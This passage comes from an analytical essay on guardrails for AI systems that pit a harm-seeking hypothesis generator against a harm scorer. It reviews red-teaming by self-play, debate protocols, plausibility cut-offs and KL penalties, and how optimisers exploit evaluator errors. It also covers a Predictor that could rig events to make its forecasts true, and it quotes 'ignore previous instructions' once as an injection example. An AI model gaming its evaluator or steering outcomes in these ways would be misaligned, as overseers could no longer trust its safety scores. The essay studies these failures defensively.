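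The variety of the attacks levelled off after five rounds. Yun and colleagues conclude that a few rounds are enough to cover the different kinds of attack, but the variety would also level off if the attacker were unable to find the remaining kinds.

Keeping the classifier fixed means one fewer component changes during training, but it also leaves the classifier's errors in place. Some of the printed prompts look mild, such as a question about whether it is wrong to dislike someone of a different race and a yes-or-no question about whether it is wrong to want to hurt people. The wider range of attacks may therefore include a wider range of classifier errors. The method would also fail with a classifier that scores refusals as toxic, as the RoBERTa classifier did in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, because the reward would stay high after the target learned to refuse.

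A guardrail's hypotheses are about the world, so it has no target model to retrain. The nearest equivalent would be to stop rewarding the generator for hypotheses it has already found, while leaving the harm scorer unchanged. The generator would keep searching for new ones, and the scorer wouldn't learn to treat alarming hypotheses as false.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, removed the separate rounds. One language model plays both attacker and defender, and both roles learn at every step, while a fixed judge scores the results. Half of the starting requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them, because otherwise it could win by refusing everything. On one test, a rival form of adversarial training cut the share of harmless requests that a Llama model answered from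 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. With Liu and colleagues' method, the share was 94.8 per cent.

They also trained each role on its own. Against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of the attacker's prompts used a single tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of prompts when both roles learned. A defender trained only on fixed attacks soon became almost perfect against them but did worse on unfamiliar ones. On one set of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model, 50.5 per cent after training on fixed attacks and 37.2 per cent after self-play.

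Self-play could also damage other abilities. In a version that wrote out hidden reasoning before each answer, the model's win rate on a test of ordinary conversation fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Mixing in ordinary examples restored it to 38.1 per cent but lost some of the safety gain. Self-play may not have caused the drop, because training on fixed attacks lowered the win rate about as much, and self-play without the hidden reasoning did not lower it.

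None of this training became visibly unstable, but the runs lasted only 200 steps. They also used a shrinking step size and a penalty for moving away from the original model, which works as damping. They don't show what would happen if training ran longer or if the judge were learning too.

### What the guarantees assume

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every possible prompt. If even one prompt produced an unsafe response, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so the two wouldn't be at an equilibrium. As they acknowledge in the paper's appendix, the theorem doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium. The two-number game also has an equilibrium, but plain training moves away from it. In the theorem, "safe" also means only that the judge rates the response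 as safe, so an equilibrium could still include any number of exploits of the judge.

The prover-verifier experiment relies on a different kind of equilibrium, called a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first and the other plays its best response. Kirchner and colleagues make the verifier the leader. They prove that such an equilibrium exists if and only if there is a prover whose solutions are always correct and accepted, paired with a verifier that no incorrect solution can fool. The proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which isn't true of real language models, and it doesn't show how to find the equilibrium with neural networks.

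*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest closer to the guardrail's, because one side estimates probabilities. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and states whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can check directly. The prover earns reward only if it correctly identifies the direction of an error.

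This design deals with arguments that contain a flaw nobody can find. For example, a prover can argue that a huge number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains a factor. Both sides may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, yet neither can find a range that contains a factor. In earlier forms of debate, the honest side would lose because it couldn't point to the mistake. Here, the estimator can spread its doubt over all the ranges, and the prover gains almost nothing because it can't find the mistake either. The estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided each step is split into only a few smaller claims. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten.

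The stability condition in this work concerns arguments, not training. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. A conclusion that rests on a majority of studies, two thirds of which support it, has a ρ of 4. A chain of twenty claims that must all be true has a ρ of 20, so an error rate of 1 per cent per claim could make the conclusion wrong 20 per cent of the time. The condition is easy to get wrong: a revision in July 2026 corrected the definition in an earlier version, which had led to an error in the main theorem.

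Fragile arguments also make training harder. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth to which the debate breaks the claim down. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 in the majority-of-studies example and 1/160,000 in the chain-of-twenty example. The results also assume that training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, this time with the prover as leader, and they guarantee correct answers only on most questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no training experiments.

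An honest estimator can defeat a false argument even if the argument is fragile. The stability condition is needed only so that a prover can win with a true argument. When every available argument for a true claim is fragile, the protocol rejects the claim, which the paper describes as erring on the side of safety. That description is right if the prover is arguing that an action is safe. But a harm-seeking generator argues that an action is dangerous, so rejecting its argument lets the action go ahead. The hazards most likely to be missed this way are those in which many things have to go wrong together.

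## Can a plausibility constraint keep the generator in check?

Developers could restrict the generator to hypotheses that the evidence supports, instead of fixing exploits one at a time. A cut-off does this by excluding every hypothesis below some level of plausibility, and the generator then searches for the most harmful one that remains. A penalty excludes nothing, but it discourages the generator from proposing any hypothesis more often than its posterior probability warrants. Both methods can work well against far-fetched stories, but they do little about a harm scorer that overrates a plausible hypothesis.

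### The cut-off

Proposition 4.5 in the paper by Bengio and colleagues uses a cut-off. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least plausible and keeps a hypothesis only if

posterior of h ≥ α × (posterior of h + posteriors of all more plausible hypotheses)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the hypotheses that remain. For the pumps, the shares are:

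| Hypothesis | Posterior | Running total | Share of running total | Probability of harm if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as tested | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Alarming logs | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Dosing-unit error | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.082 | 0.6 |
| Tampered update | 0.0199 | 0.9999 | 0.0199 | 0.9 |
| Chain of coincidences | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

If the harm scorer is accurate, an α of 0.05 keeps the first three hypotheses and gives a worst case of 0.6. An α of 0.01 also admits the tampered update and raises the worst case to 0.9. The set includes the coincidences only when α is 0.0001 or less. Once a hypothesis is in the set, its plausibility no longer affects the worst case, so a hospital that chose 0.01 would have a valid upper bound on the risk even if somebody had tampered with the file. The product criterion gave 0.6, which would have been too low in that case.

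The guarantee holds if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, where δ is the chance of failure that the developers will accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case probability of harm in the set is at least as high as the true probability, for every action and at every moment. Unlike Proposition 3.3, this guarantee doesn't require a large dataset, independent observations or hypotheses that make different predictions. The proposition's other conditions, on the candidates and the prior, still apply.

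The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior, which never rises on average when the true hypothesis generates the data. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, buying the share and waiting for that price would be profitable on average, so the chance is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis's posterior therefore stays above δ times its prior. This bound is greater than α, and the running total never exceeds 1, so the true hypothesis stays in the set.

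The condition on α is strict. With a δ of 0.05, an α of 0.01 is small enough only if the true hypothesis had a prior above 0.2, and nobody knows that prior. If the prior halves with each bit of description, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 10^-30, so α would have to be below about 4 × 10^-32. A cut-off that low admits the coincidences and many far less likely stories. The set is always finite, but it grows quickly as α falls. When the leading hypothesis has a posterior of 0.60, the set can hold at most 10 hypotheses at an α of 0.05, 51 at 0.01 and about 5,100 at 0.0001. Bengio and colleagues also say that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

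The result also depends on how finely the developers divide the hypotheses. If they split the dosing-unit error into a hundred equally likely versions, one for each drug, each version has a posterior of 0.0008. An α of 0.05 then excludes all of them along with the tampered-update hypothesis, the worst case falls to 0.001 and the guardrail approves the update. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because splitting a hypothesis also splits its prior, so the developers should have lowered α to match.

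Partial stories cause the opposite problem. Because they overlap, the running total is no longer meaningful, and developers would probably replace the rule with a simple minimum posterior. Suppose the minimum is 0.05. "Something goes wrong and a patient gets a dangerous dose" has a posterior of 0.067 and a harm probability of 1, so the guardrail blocks the update. For a safer action, the generator could add harmless alternatives to that story until its posterior reached 0.05. With a limit of 0.1 on the harm probability, the guardrail would then block any action whose total risk exceeded 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. The cautious rule would again amount to averaging, but with a stricter limit. As with the minimum harm probability discussed earlier, developers would need to restrict what form a story can take.

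A low cut-off can help the guardrail block tampering with data. Suppose one hypothesis defines harm as a patient receiving a dangerous dose, and another defines it as the hospital's records showing that a patient did. While the records are accurate, both predict the same data, so no evidence can favour either. If the records become inaccurate, the data will favour the second definition, because the data come from the records. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α very probably keeps both hypotheses in the set until this first happens. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail has a chance to block the first attempt.

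### Strict and loose cut-offs in the slot-machine test

The only measurements of this cut-off come from the simulated slot machine described earlier. Bengio and colleagues compared four guardrails: averaging, the product criterion, the cut-off, and a "cheating" guardrail that had access to the hidden string and therefore to the true probability of an explosion. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit. An episode lasted up to 25 plays and ended early if the guardrail blocked all ten arms.

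When α was close to 0, the cut-off guardrail rejected almost every action, even with a loose limit. When α was close to 1, it checked little beyond the most plausible string and rejected few actions, so the agent died often. Intermediate values performed much like averaging, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse, so the cut-off had no clear advantage over averaging in this test.

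Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate when the limit was 0.1, because a limit on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk over many actions. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent risk, lead to an explosion about 93 per cent of the time.

They also ran 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms at random and no guardrail intervened, to see how often the worst case in the set was at least as high as the true risk. Because all 1,024 strings started out equally likely, the guarantee is vacuous once α exceeds about 0.001. For larger values of α, the worst case was high enough much more often than the guarantee required. But among actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk when α was large. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, so an average over all actions can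 hide failures on the ones that matter most.

### A penalty for leaving the posterior

The second constraint lets the generator propose anything, at a price. Let q(h) be the share of its proposals that go to hypothesis h, p(h) the posterior and s(h) the harm score. The generator maximises

average of s(h) − b × KL(q, p)

where the average is over its proposals. The KL divergence, which measured how far a trained model had moved from its starting point in the over-optimisation experiments, here measures how far the proposals have moved from the posterior. The number b sets the price.

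To find the best q, define a new distribution

q*(h) = p(h) × exp(s(h)/b) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the shares sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(h) = b log(q*(h)/p(h)) + b log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

b log Z − b × KL(q, q*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*. The generator's optimal distribution is therefore q*, the posterior multiplied by exp(harm score / b) and rescaled.

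*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which concerns language models trained on human feedback, derives the same formula with the sign reversed. An imaginary adversary incurs a KL penalty for moving away from what the developers believe about a reward, and its best choice is to tilt those beliefs towards low rewards. The adversary stays close to the original beliefs if the penalty is heavy and can tilt them freely if it is light.

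The table below shows how the proposals divide in the pump example. The last column assumes the faulty scorer gives the alarming-logs hypothesis a harm probability of 0.95, while the other columns use the true harm probabilities.

| b | Two harmless hypotheses | Dosing-unit error | Tampered update | Coincidences | Alarming logs, faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 13% | 4% | 0.02% | 49% |
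| 0.2 | 21% | 37% | 41% | 0.3% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 16% | 82% | 1% | 95% |
| 0.02 | about 0% | about 0% | 57% | 43% | 99% |
| 0.01 | about 0% | about 0% | 1% | 99% | 95% |

The penalty works well when the scores are accurate and b is 0.1. Almost all the generator's proposals are the two serious hazards, and about 1 per cent are the coincidences. Since no harm score exceeds 1, the exponential can multiply a hypothesis's weight by at most exp(1/b), which is about 22,000 here. Splitting a story into more versions doesn't increase its total weight, because the posterior has an exponent of 1, whereas the earlier calculation used an exponent below 1.

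However, the penalty b is easy to set too low. Cutting it from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the coincidences from 1 to 43 per cent of proposals.

No setting of the penalty corrects for the faulty score. At a b of 0.1, the alarming-logs hypothesis takes 95 per cent of the proposals, leaving about 4 per cent for the tampered update and less than 1 per cent for the dosing-unit error. Raising b only lowers the hypothesis's share towards its posterior of 30 per cent, and by then the generator is mostly proposing harmless hypotheses. Lowering b displaces it only below about 0.006, where the coincidences become the most common proposals. The cut-off fails too, because any α up to a third admits the alarming-logs hypothesis and gives a worst case of at least 0.95, and any larger α excludes every real hazard.

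*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows that under this kind of penalty, the ratio of two outputs' shares equals the ratio of their original probabilities times the exponential of their score difference divided by b, the penalty's weight. When two outputs start out equally plausible, their relative shares depend only on the score, even if the score is wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) concludes that, for models trained on automatically checked answers, a limit on the divergence guarantees that exploits stay rare only if they are already rare in the original distribution and the limit is tight.

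Both constraints also inherit the plausibility scorer's mistakes. If the scorer gave the coincidences a posterior of 0.02 instead of 0.0001, they would make up about 69 per cent of the proposals under the penalty with b = 0.1, even with a perfect harm scorer.

The penalty does give the guardrail a useful number. The highest value that the objective can reach is b log Z, which for the pumps is about 0.53 at a b of 0.1. That is well above the plain average of 0.067 and below the absolute worst case of 1. It isn't an upper bound on the true risk by itself, but the formula for Z implies that

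true probability of harm ≤ b log Z + b log(1 / posterior of the true hypothesis)

If somebody tampered with the update, the right-hand side is 0.53 + 0.39 = 0.92, just above the true probability of 0.9. A developer would have to add the second term as a margin, and it is large when the truth looks unlikely. The faulty score raises b log Z to about 0.83, so the guardrail would also be more cautious than it should be.

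### Errors without a ceiling

The penalty's protection against far-fetched stories depends on the harm score having an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues proved that without one, a generator can get an enormous reward while incurring almost no penalty if the rewards are heavy-tailed. Rewards are heavy-tailed when the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a scorer makes errors larger than t with probability 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion proposals. If the generator raises their frequency to one in a hundred, its average score goes up by about 10 or more, at a divergence of about 0.15. Even rarer errors can give the same gain with less divergence. Errors above a million have a probability of 10^-18, and raising that to one in 100,000 again adds about 10, at a divergence of about 0.0003. By shifting to proposals with ever larger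 and rarer errors, the generator can keep its gain and make the penalty arbitrarily small. Nearly all its other proposals stay the same, so they are no better than before training.

This trick fails when the error distribution has light tails. For example, if the probability of an error larger than t were exp(−t), a gain of 10 from very large errors would always require a divergence of nearly 10.

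A harm score between 0 and 1 has no extreme values for the generator to exploit. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of d can raise the average of such a score by at most √(d/2), so a divergence of 0.0003 can raise it by at most about 0.012. Developers would lose this protection if they rewarded the number of victims. They could also lose it accidentally if they rewarded the raw number that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability, since that number usually has no upper limit.

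The cap must apply to each score separately. Kwa and colleagues find that the problem remains if the cap applies to the generator's average score instead. Once the average is close to its cap, the generator gains more from reducing the penalty, and it can keep the average high with the smallest penalty by making a huge error very rarely. They also warn that capping can introduce another error when the real stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

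The finding that real reward models don't seem to have heavy-tailed errors rests partly on an adversarial search for text that a model with 7 billion parameters would score very highly. If a generator produced the highest-scoring text from that search 1 per cent of the time, its divergence would be about 13 and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible texts, so it doesn't rule out larger errors.

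If a score has heavy tails, changing the penalty can help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a related measure that limits the influence of rare, extreme rewards. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, capping this divergence at any fixed value also caps the reward a model can receive.

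None of this helps with errors inside the permitted range. Kwa and colleagues' theorem that stronger optimisation keeps improving the true result assumes that errors are independent of true values. They give a counterexample for when this assumption fails, with light-tailed errors that average zero at every true value. The errors occur only among items of middling quality, so those items get the highest scores. A score of 0.95 for a harmless hypothesis is this kind of error, and a cap at 1 does not correct it.

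### Crashes that look like traffic

Researchers have searched for harmful scenarios under learned plausibility constraints for several years, mostly to test self-driving cars. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such method, called STRIVE. It judges plausibility with a neural network trained on recorded traffic, whereas adaptive stress testing had judged pedestrians' movements against a simple statistical model.

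The network represents each vehicle's future path as a short list of numbers and gives each list a probability. STRIVE takes a real eight-second scene, keeps the first two seconds unchanged and adjusts the numbers for the remaining six seconds until some vehicle hits the car under test. It penalises improbable paths and large departures from the original scene.

At full strength, this penalty made collisions hard to produce, because the recorded traffic contained none. Rempe and colleagues therefore relaxed it for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the tested car and kept it for the rest. The exempted vehicle still had to steer and accelerate in physically possible ways. A correct posterior wouldn't need this exception, because it would assign rare hazards the small probability they actually have. But a plausibility scorer trained mostly on uneventful cases could rate every hazard as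 implausible, and a constraint based on it would then exclude the hazards the generator is meant to find.

STRIVE also checks whether the tested car could have avoided the crash. A second search keeps the other vehicles on the same paths and looks for a safe path for the car. If it finds none, the researchers discard the scene.

STRIVE caused a rule-based driving program to collide in 27.4 per cent of the scenes it tried, compared with 1.2 per cent of the unmodified versions. The second search found a safe path in 86.8 per cent of the new collisions. Head-on collisions were the most common type, partly because the program couldn't change lanes, a real limitation that the search had exploited. Rempe and colleagues also compared STRIVE with a search that had no traffic model and controlled one vehicle chosen in advance, this time testing a car that replayed its recorded path. The vehicle causing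 the crash accelerated about half as hard under STRIVE, and 83.5 per cent of the collisions were avoidable, compared with 73.4 per cent without the traffic model.

Later papers describe the same tension that led STRIVE to relax its penalty. According to *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026), searching only for collisions can produce unrealistic driving, while strict realism can make the search less effective. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) traces both problems to the data. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model fitted to it rarely produces dangerous scenarios. Real drivers also aren't trying to hit anyone, so a model made to cause collisions drives unnaturally. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) searches for dangerous starting conditions instead of changing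 how drivers behave, which could avoid the tension when ordinary reactions to those conditions are enough to cause a crash.

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a cut-off with a check for avoidability. Twice a second, the system picks one of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning for the vehicle that threatens the tested car. The method starts from the probability of a collision times the plausibility of the move, the same kind of product as in Proposition 3.3. The working system replaces this product with a cut-off, keeping the 20 most probable moves and picking the one that brings the vehicle closest to the tested car. It gives a heavy penalty to any move that a second network predicts would make a crash unavoidable. Cui and colleagues report that their scenes more often have a safe solution than those of earlier methods, and that the vehicles move more realistically.

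The cut-off applies to one move at a time, which is weaker than a cut-off on the whole scene. If each move is a tenth as probable as the most likely one, sixteen in a row produce an eight-second sequence that is 10^16 times less probable than the most likely sequence. A hypothesis generator that writes its stories word by word could pass a word-level cut-off in the same way, building a chain of coincidences from steps that each look ordinary. The avoidability check is also a learned model, so the search could exploit its errors too.

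### Worst cases that fit the data

The other older system, RAMBO, constrains a whole model of the world. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) presents it as a method for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. In model-based versions, the agent also practises inside a learned model of its environment and may exploit that model's mistakes. RAMBO guards against this by making the model pessimistic. It trains the agent to maximise reward, and trains the model to reduce that reward while still predicting the recorded data accurately.

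The idea comes from robust decision-making. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes an "uncertainty set" containing every model of the environment that is plausible given the data. The agent plans for the worst case in the set. RAMBO's set contains the models whose predictions stay close to those of the best-fitting model, on average over the recorded data. The true environment is in the set with high probability, so the agent will do at least as well in reality as in the worst case. Proposition 4.5 relies on similar reasoning.

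In practice, RAMBO replaces the limit on distance with a weighted sum, so the model minimises

λ × (the agent's expected reward) − (average log-probability of the recorded data)

On twelve tasks with simulated robots, RAMBO scored a total of 826, compared with 694 without the pessimistic training and 773 for the best rival method. It did badly on six maze tasks, scoring a total of 67, compared with 378 for the best rival. On some datasets, it worked best with λ set to zero.

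The only nonzero value of λ that Rigter and colleagues used was 0.0003. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested larger values in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*. In the example they discuss most fully, values up to 0.005 made no clear difference to the agent's reward estimates. At 0.05 and 0.1 the estimates plunged without limit, and at 0.1 training collapsed. The useful range between no effect and collapse was narrow or perhaps absent. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) also reports unstable training with RAMBO.

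Qiao and colleagues attribute the excessive pessimism partly to the constraint, which requires the model to fit the recorded data but doesn't limit its predictions outside the data, where it can predict any disaster. They propose limiting how far the model's predicted outcome can be from the recorded one and training the model towards the worst outcome within that distance. This limit directly controls the pessimism. Their method outperformed RAMBO, but it still depends on how well the model generalises outside the data.

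Other successors change the contest between the agent and the model. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the agent as the leader in a Stackelberg game and the pessimistic model as the follower, and reports better results than earlier methods on noisy robot tasks and simulated control of a fusion reactor. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops built-in pessimism and shows that one common form of it amounts to assuming the worst possible reward for every action the data don't cover.

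A guardrail is in the same position when an action is new. Nobody has installed the pump update yet, so past data may not separate the hypotheses about what it will do. The posterior can then rank them only through the prior, which in Bengio's proposal mainly measures how short a hypothesis is. "The new software reads milligrams as micrograms" and "the new software reads milligrams correctly" are about equally short, so the prior may do little to separate them.

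## Can the evaluator be made hard to exploit?

A plausibility constraint can't correct the harm score of a plausible hypothesis. Only a better evaluator can do that.

### One model proposes, another judges

In LawZero's current design, the model that proposes hypotheses has no influence over the probabilities assigned to them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues define the Explainer as a trained model that proposes a small set of statements relevant to a question, sometimes with a structure linking them. The Predictor then estimates how probable each statement is and how probable the answer is if the statement is true. They call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth".

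During training, the Explainer's proposals make the Predictor assign probabilities to facts that nobody recorded directly. For example, if a record shows that somebody claimed something, the Explainer must propose that the claim is true, and the Predictor learns from how well the claim's truth would explain the record. When the system is used, it averages the Predictor's answers over the proposed statements, because it can't average over everything that might be true.

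Suppose the question is whether the pump update will harm a patient, and the Explainer proposes the dosing-unit error. The average is

0.08 × 0.6 + 0.92 × 0.021 = 0.067

where 0.021 is the probability of harm if there is no such error. If the Explainer proposes tampering instead, the numbers change but the average is still 0.067. With consistent probabilities, the choice of statement can't change the answer, so the Explainer has nothing to exploit. The cautious rule lacks this protection, because its answer is 0.6 if one of these stories wins and 0.9 if the other does. But a guardrail that returned to averaging would give up the rule's caution.

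The Explainer is also not a harm-seeking generator. The paper's account of it includes no training objective and no reward for predicting harm. It should still propose real hazards when asked about dangerous doses, because they affect the answer. The paper's guarantees don't cover a design that rewards the Explainer for predicting harm.

### A target the generator can't move

Under the paper's Requirement 3.34, the Predictor's training objective reaches its minimum of zero only when every answer equals the posterior. The posterior depends only on the prior and a fixed dataset, so a generator's proposals can't change it. This removes one cause of the circling that can occur when developers retrain a scorer on its latest exploits.

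Requirement 3.36 forbids any training signal that rewards or selects a Predictor because of what its answers would bring about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains why, using the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also predicts World Cup results. He can make his prediction accurate by forecasting a Brazil loss and then playing badly on purpose. A Predictor rewarded for how events turned out after it answered would have a similar incentive to influence those events. Developers may add those outcomes to a later dataset as ordinary records, but they can't use them to train or select the current Predictor.

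Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, called consequence-invariance. Training is consequence-invariant if relabelling future events, in any way that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged, does not change the objective or how the Predictor changes at each step. One such relabelling swaps heads and tails for every future coin toss. An objective that favoured Predictors whose answers led to heads would fail, because after the swap it would favour those whose answers led to tails.

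In one of the paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer the number towards 10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10. It could still steer the number towards zero, because swapping positive and negative leaves zero unchanged. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to test from a model's answers, and that its exact relation to Requirement 3.36 needs more work.

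All of this removes the Predictor's incentive to bias its answers, but a hypothesis generator can still exploit the Predictor's mistakes.

### One error is enough

The paper's main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount even behind a guardrail. The bound is

C × R

R is the largest fraction of Predictors that are dangerous before training, in any group with about the same training loss. C is the most that training can multiply this fraction by. Nobody can calculate either number directly in practice, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot must wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred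 makes any particular error, and the errors are independent, only a fraction of 10^-20,000 make all 10,000 errors. They offer this as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence.

One overrated hypothesis is enough for a generator to exploit the evaluator. If each of 10,000 hypotheses independently has a 1 per cent chance of being overrated, about 100 will be, and the chance that none is overrated is about 2 × 10^-44. At least one exploit is therefore almost certain, even though the same calculation makes coordinated deception look almost impossible. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes from the theorem.

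The Predictor's accuracy guarantee has a similar gap. It defines a failure as confidence that the posterior doesn't justify, for example a probability above 0.9 when the posterior is below 0.8. As training continues, the share of questions asked in use that produce such failures goes to zero. Any particular Predictor may still be badly overconfident on rare questions, and a generator trained on its scores would search for those questions. If one question in a million produces a failure, ordinary users will almost never ask one, but such questions could make up most of a trained generator's proposals. To apply the guarantee to a harm-seeking generator, developers would have to show that the Predictor stays accurate even when questions are selected to exploit its errors.

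The paper doesn't cover adversarial queries, although its conclusion gives reasons to expect some resistance to them. The system records untrusted text as something somebody wrote, so it treats "ignore previous instructions" as evidence about the writer instead of a command. This might stop the Predictor from following instructions in a hypothesis, but it wouldn't correct an inflated harm score, because the Predictor evaluates a hypothesis as a possible fact about the world and not as something somebody wrote.

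The design deals with the flood hypothesis because the guardrail LawZero describes compares the risk of harm if the system releases its answer with the risk if it doesn't. However, the paper measures the difference in log-odds, which are log(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. For the pumps, an increase in risk from 0.001 to 0.067 is 4.3 log-odds. If there is also an independent 50 per cent chance of a flood that harms patients, the same change in pump risk adds only about 0.13 to the log-odds of harm. A high background risk could therefore stop a guardrail with a fixed limit from detecting a hazard.

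### Do the probabilities add up?

A model may give answers that don't reflect what it has learned, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to state its reasons as statements with probabilities. They argue that a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must make those probabilities inconsistent, which the training objective penalises. They concede that the network might contain knowledge it can't express as statements, so this is only a partial solution.

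The alarming-logs error shows what a consistency check can do. Suppose the Predictor correctly answers 0.067 when asked directly about harm, but gives 0.95 when told that the logs contain alarming words. Averaging over whether they do gives

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.095 = 0.35

The two answers differ by about 2 log-odds, so a check would flag the error. But the Predictor can become consistent either by lowering the 0.95 or by raising its direct answer to 0.35. Both changes make it equally consistent, so the choice between them has to be based on data, and there may be few data about a new update.

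The identity behind this check is the law of total probability:

P(X) = sum over z of P(z) × P(X | z)

Here X is the event in question and z ranges over the possible states of some hidden fact. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven current language models obey the formula. None of them had LawZero's training, so the results don't show how consistent a trained Predictor would be.

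In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the hidden fact is whether one newspaper is careful or careless. The model must infer this from the newspaper's record. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the newspaper is careful, 0.114 that the plant closes if the newspaper is careful, and 0.374 that it closes if the newspaper is careless. Together they give a probability of 0.307 that the plant closes. Potash asked for each number in a separate call, so that a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. He then compared the model's direct estimate that the plant closes with the probability implied by its other answers. Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points.

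| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The first and last columns are averages over 90 items. To measure the persistent gap, Potash asked some questions in three wordings and removed the part of the gap that came from rewording. That column uses fewer items and a different kind of average, so its values can be larger than those in the first. The persistent gap was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from unstable answers, which repeated sampling would smooth out. Much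 more of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings.

A generator trained on the scores could exploit persistent gaps by learning which stories produce a gap in its favour. The gaps mostly varied from item to item instead of leaning in one direction, so developers can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount. Longer reasoning didn't help. The two most consistent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, and for a given question, wordings that led to more reasoning didn't produce larger or smaller gaps.

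The gap does work as a warning. In each model, answers with a gap above 0.5 had between 2.2 and 4.8 times the error of answers with a gap below 0.1. Arithmetic guarantees part of this, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. But the gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong. When it was above 0.5, the total was closer to the truth for 64 per cent of Gemini's answers but only 28 per cent of Haiku's.

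Potash also kept only items whose target and hidden-fact probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, because consistency is too easy near 0 and 1. The dosing-unit error, the tampered update and the chain of coincidences all have posteriors below 0.1, so the test did not cover cases like them. The questions were also fixed in advance, not chosen by a generator searching for a model's worst inconsistencies.

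### Adding more scorers

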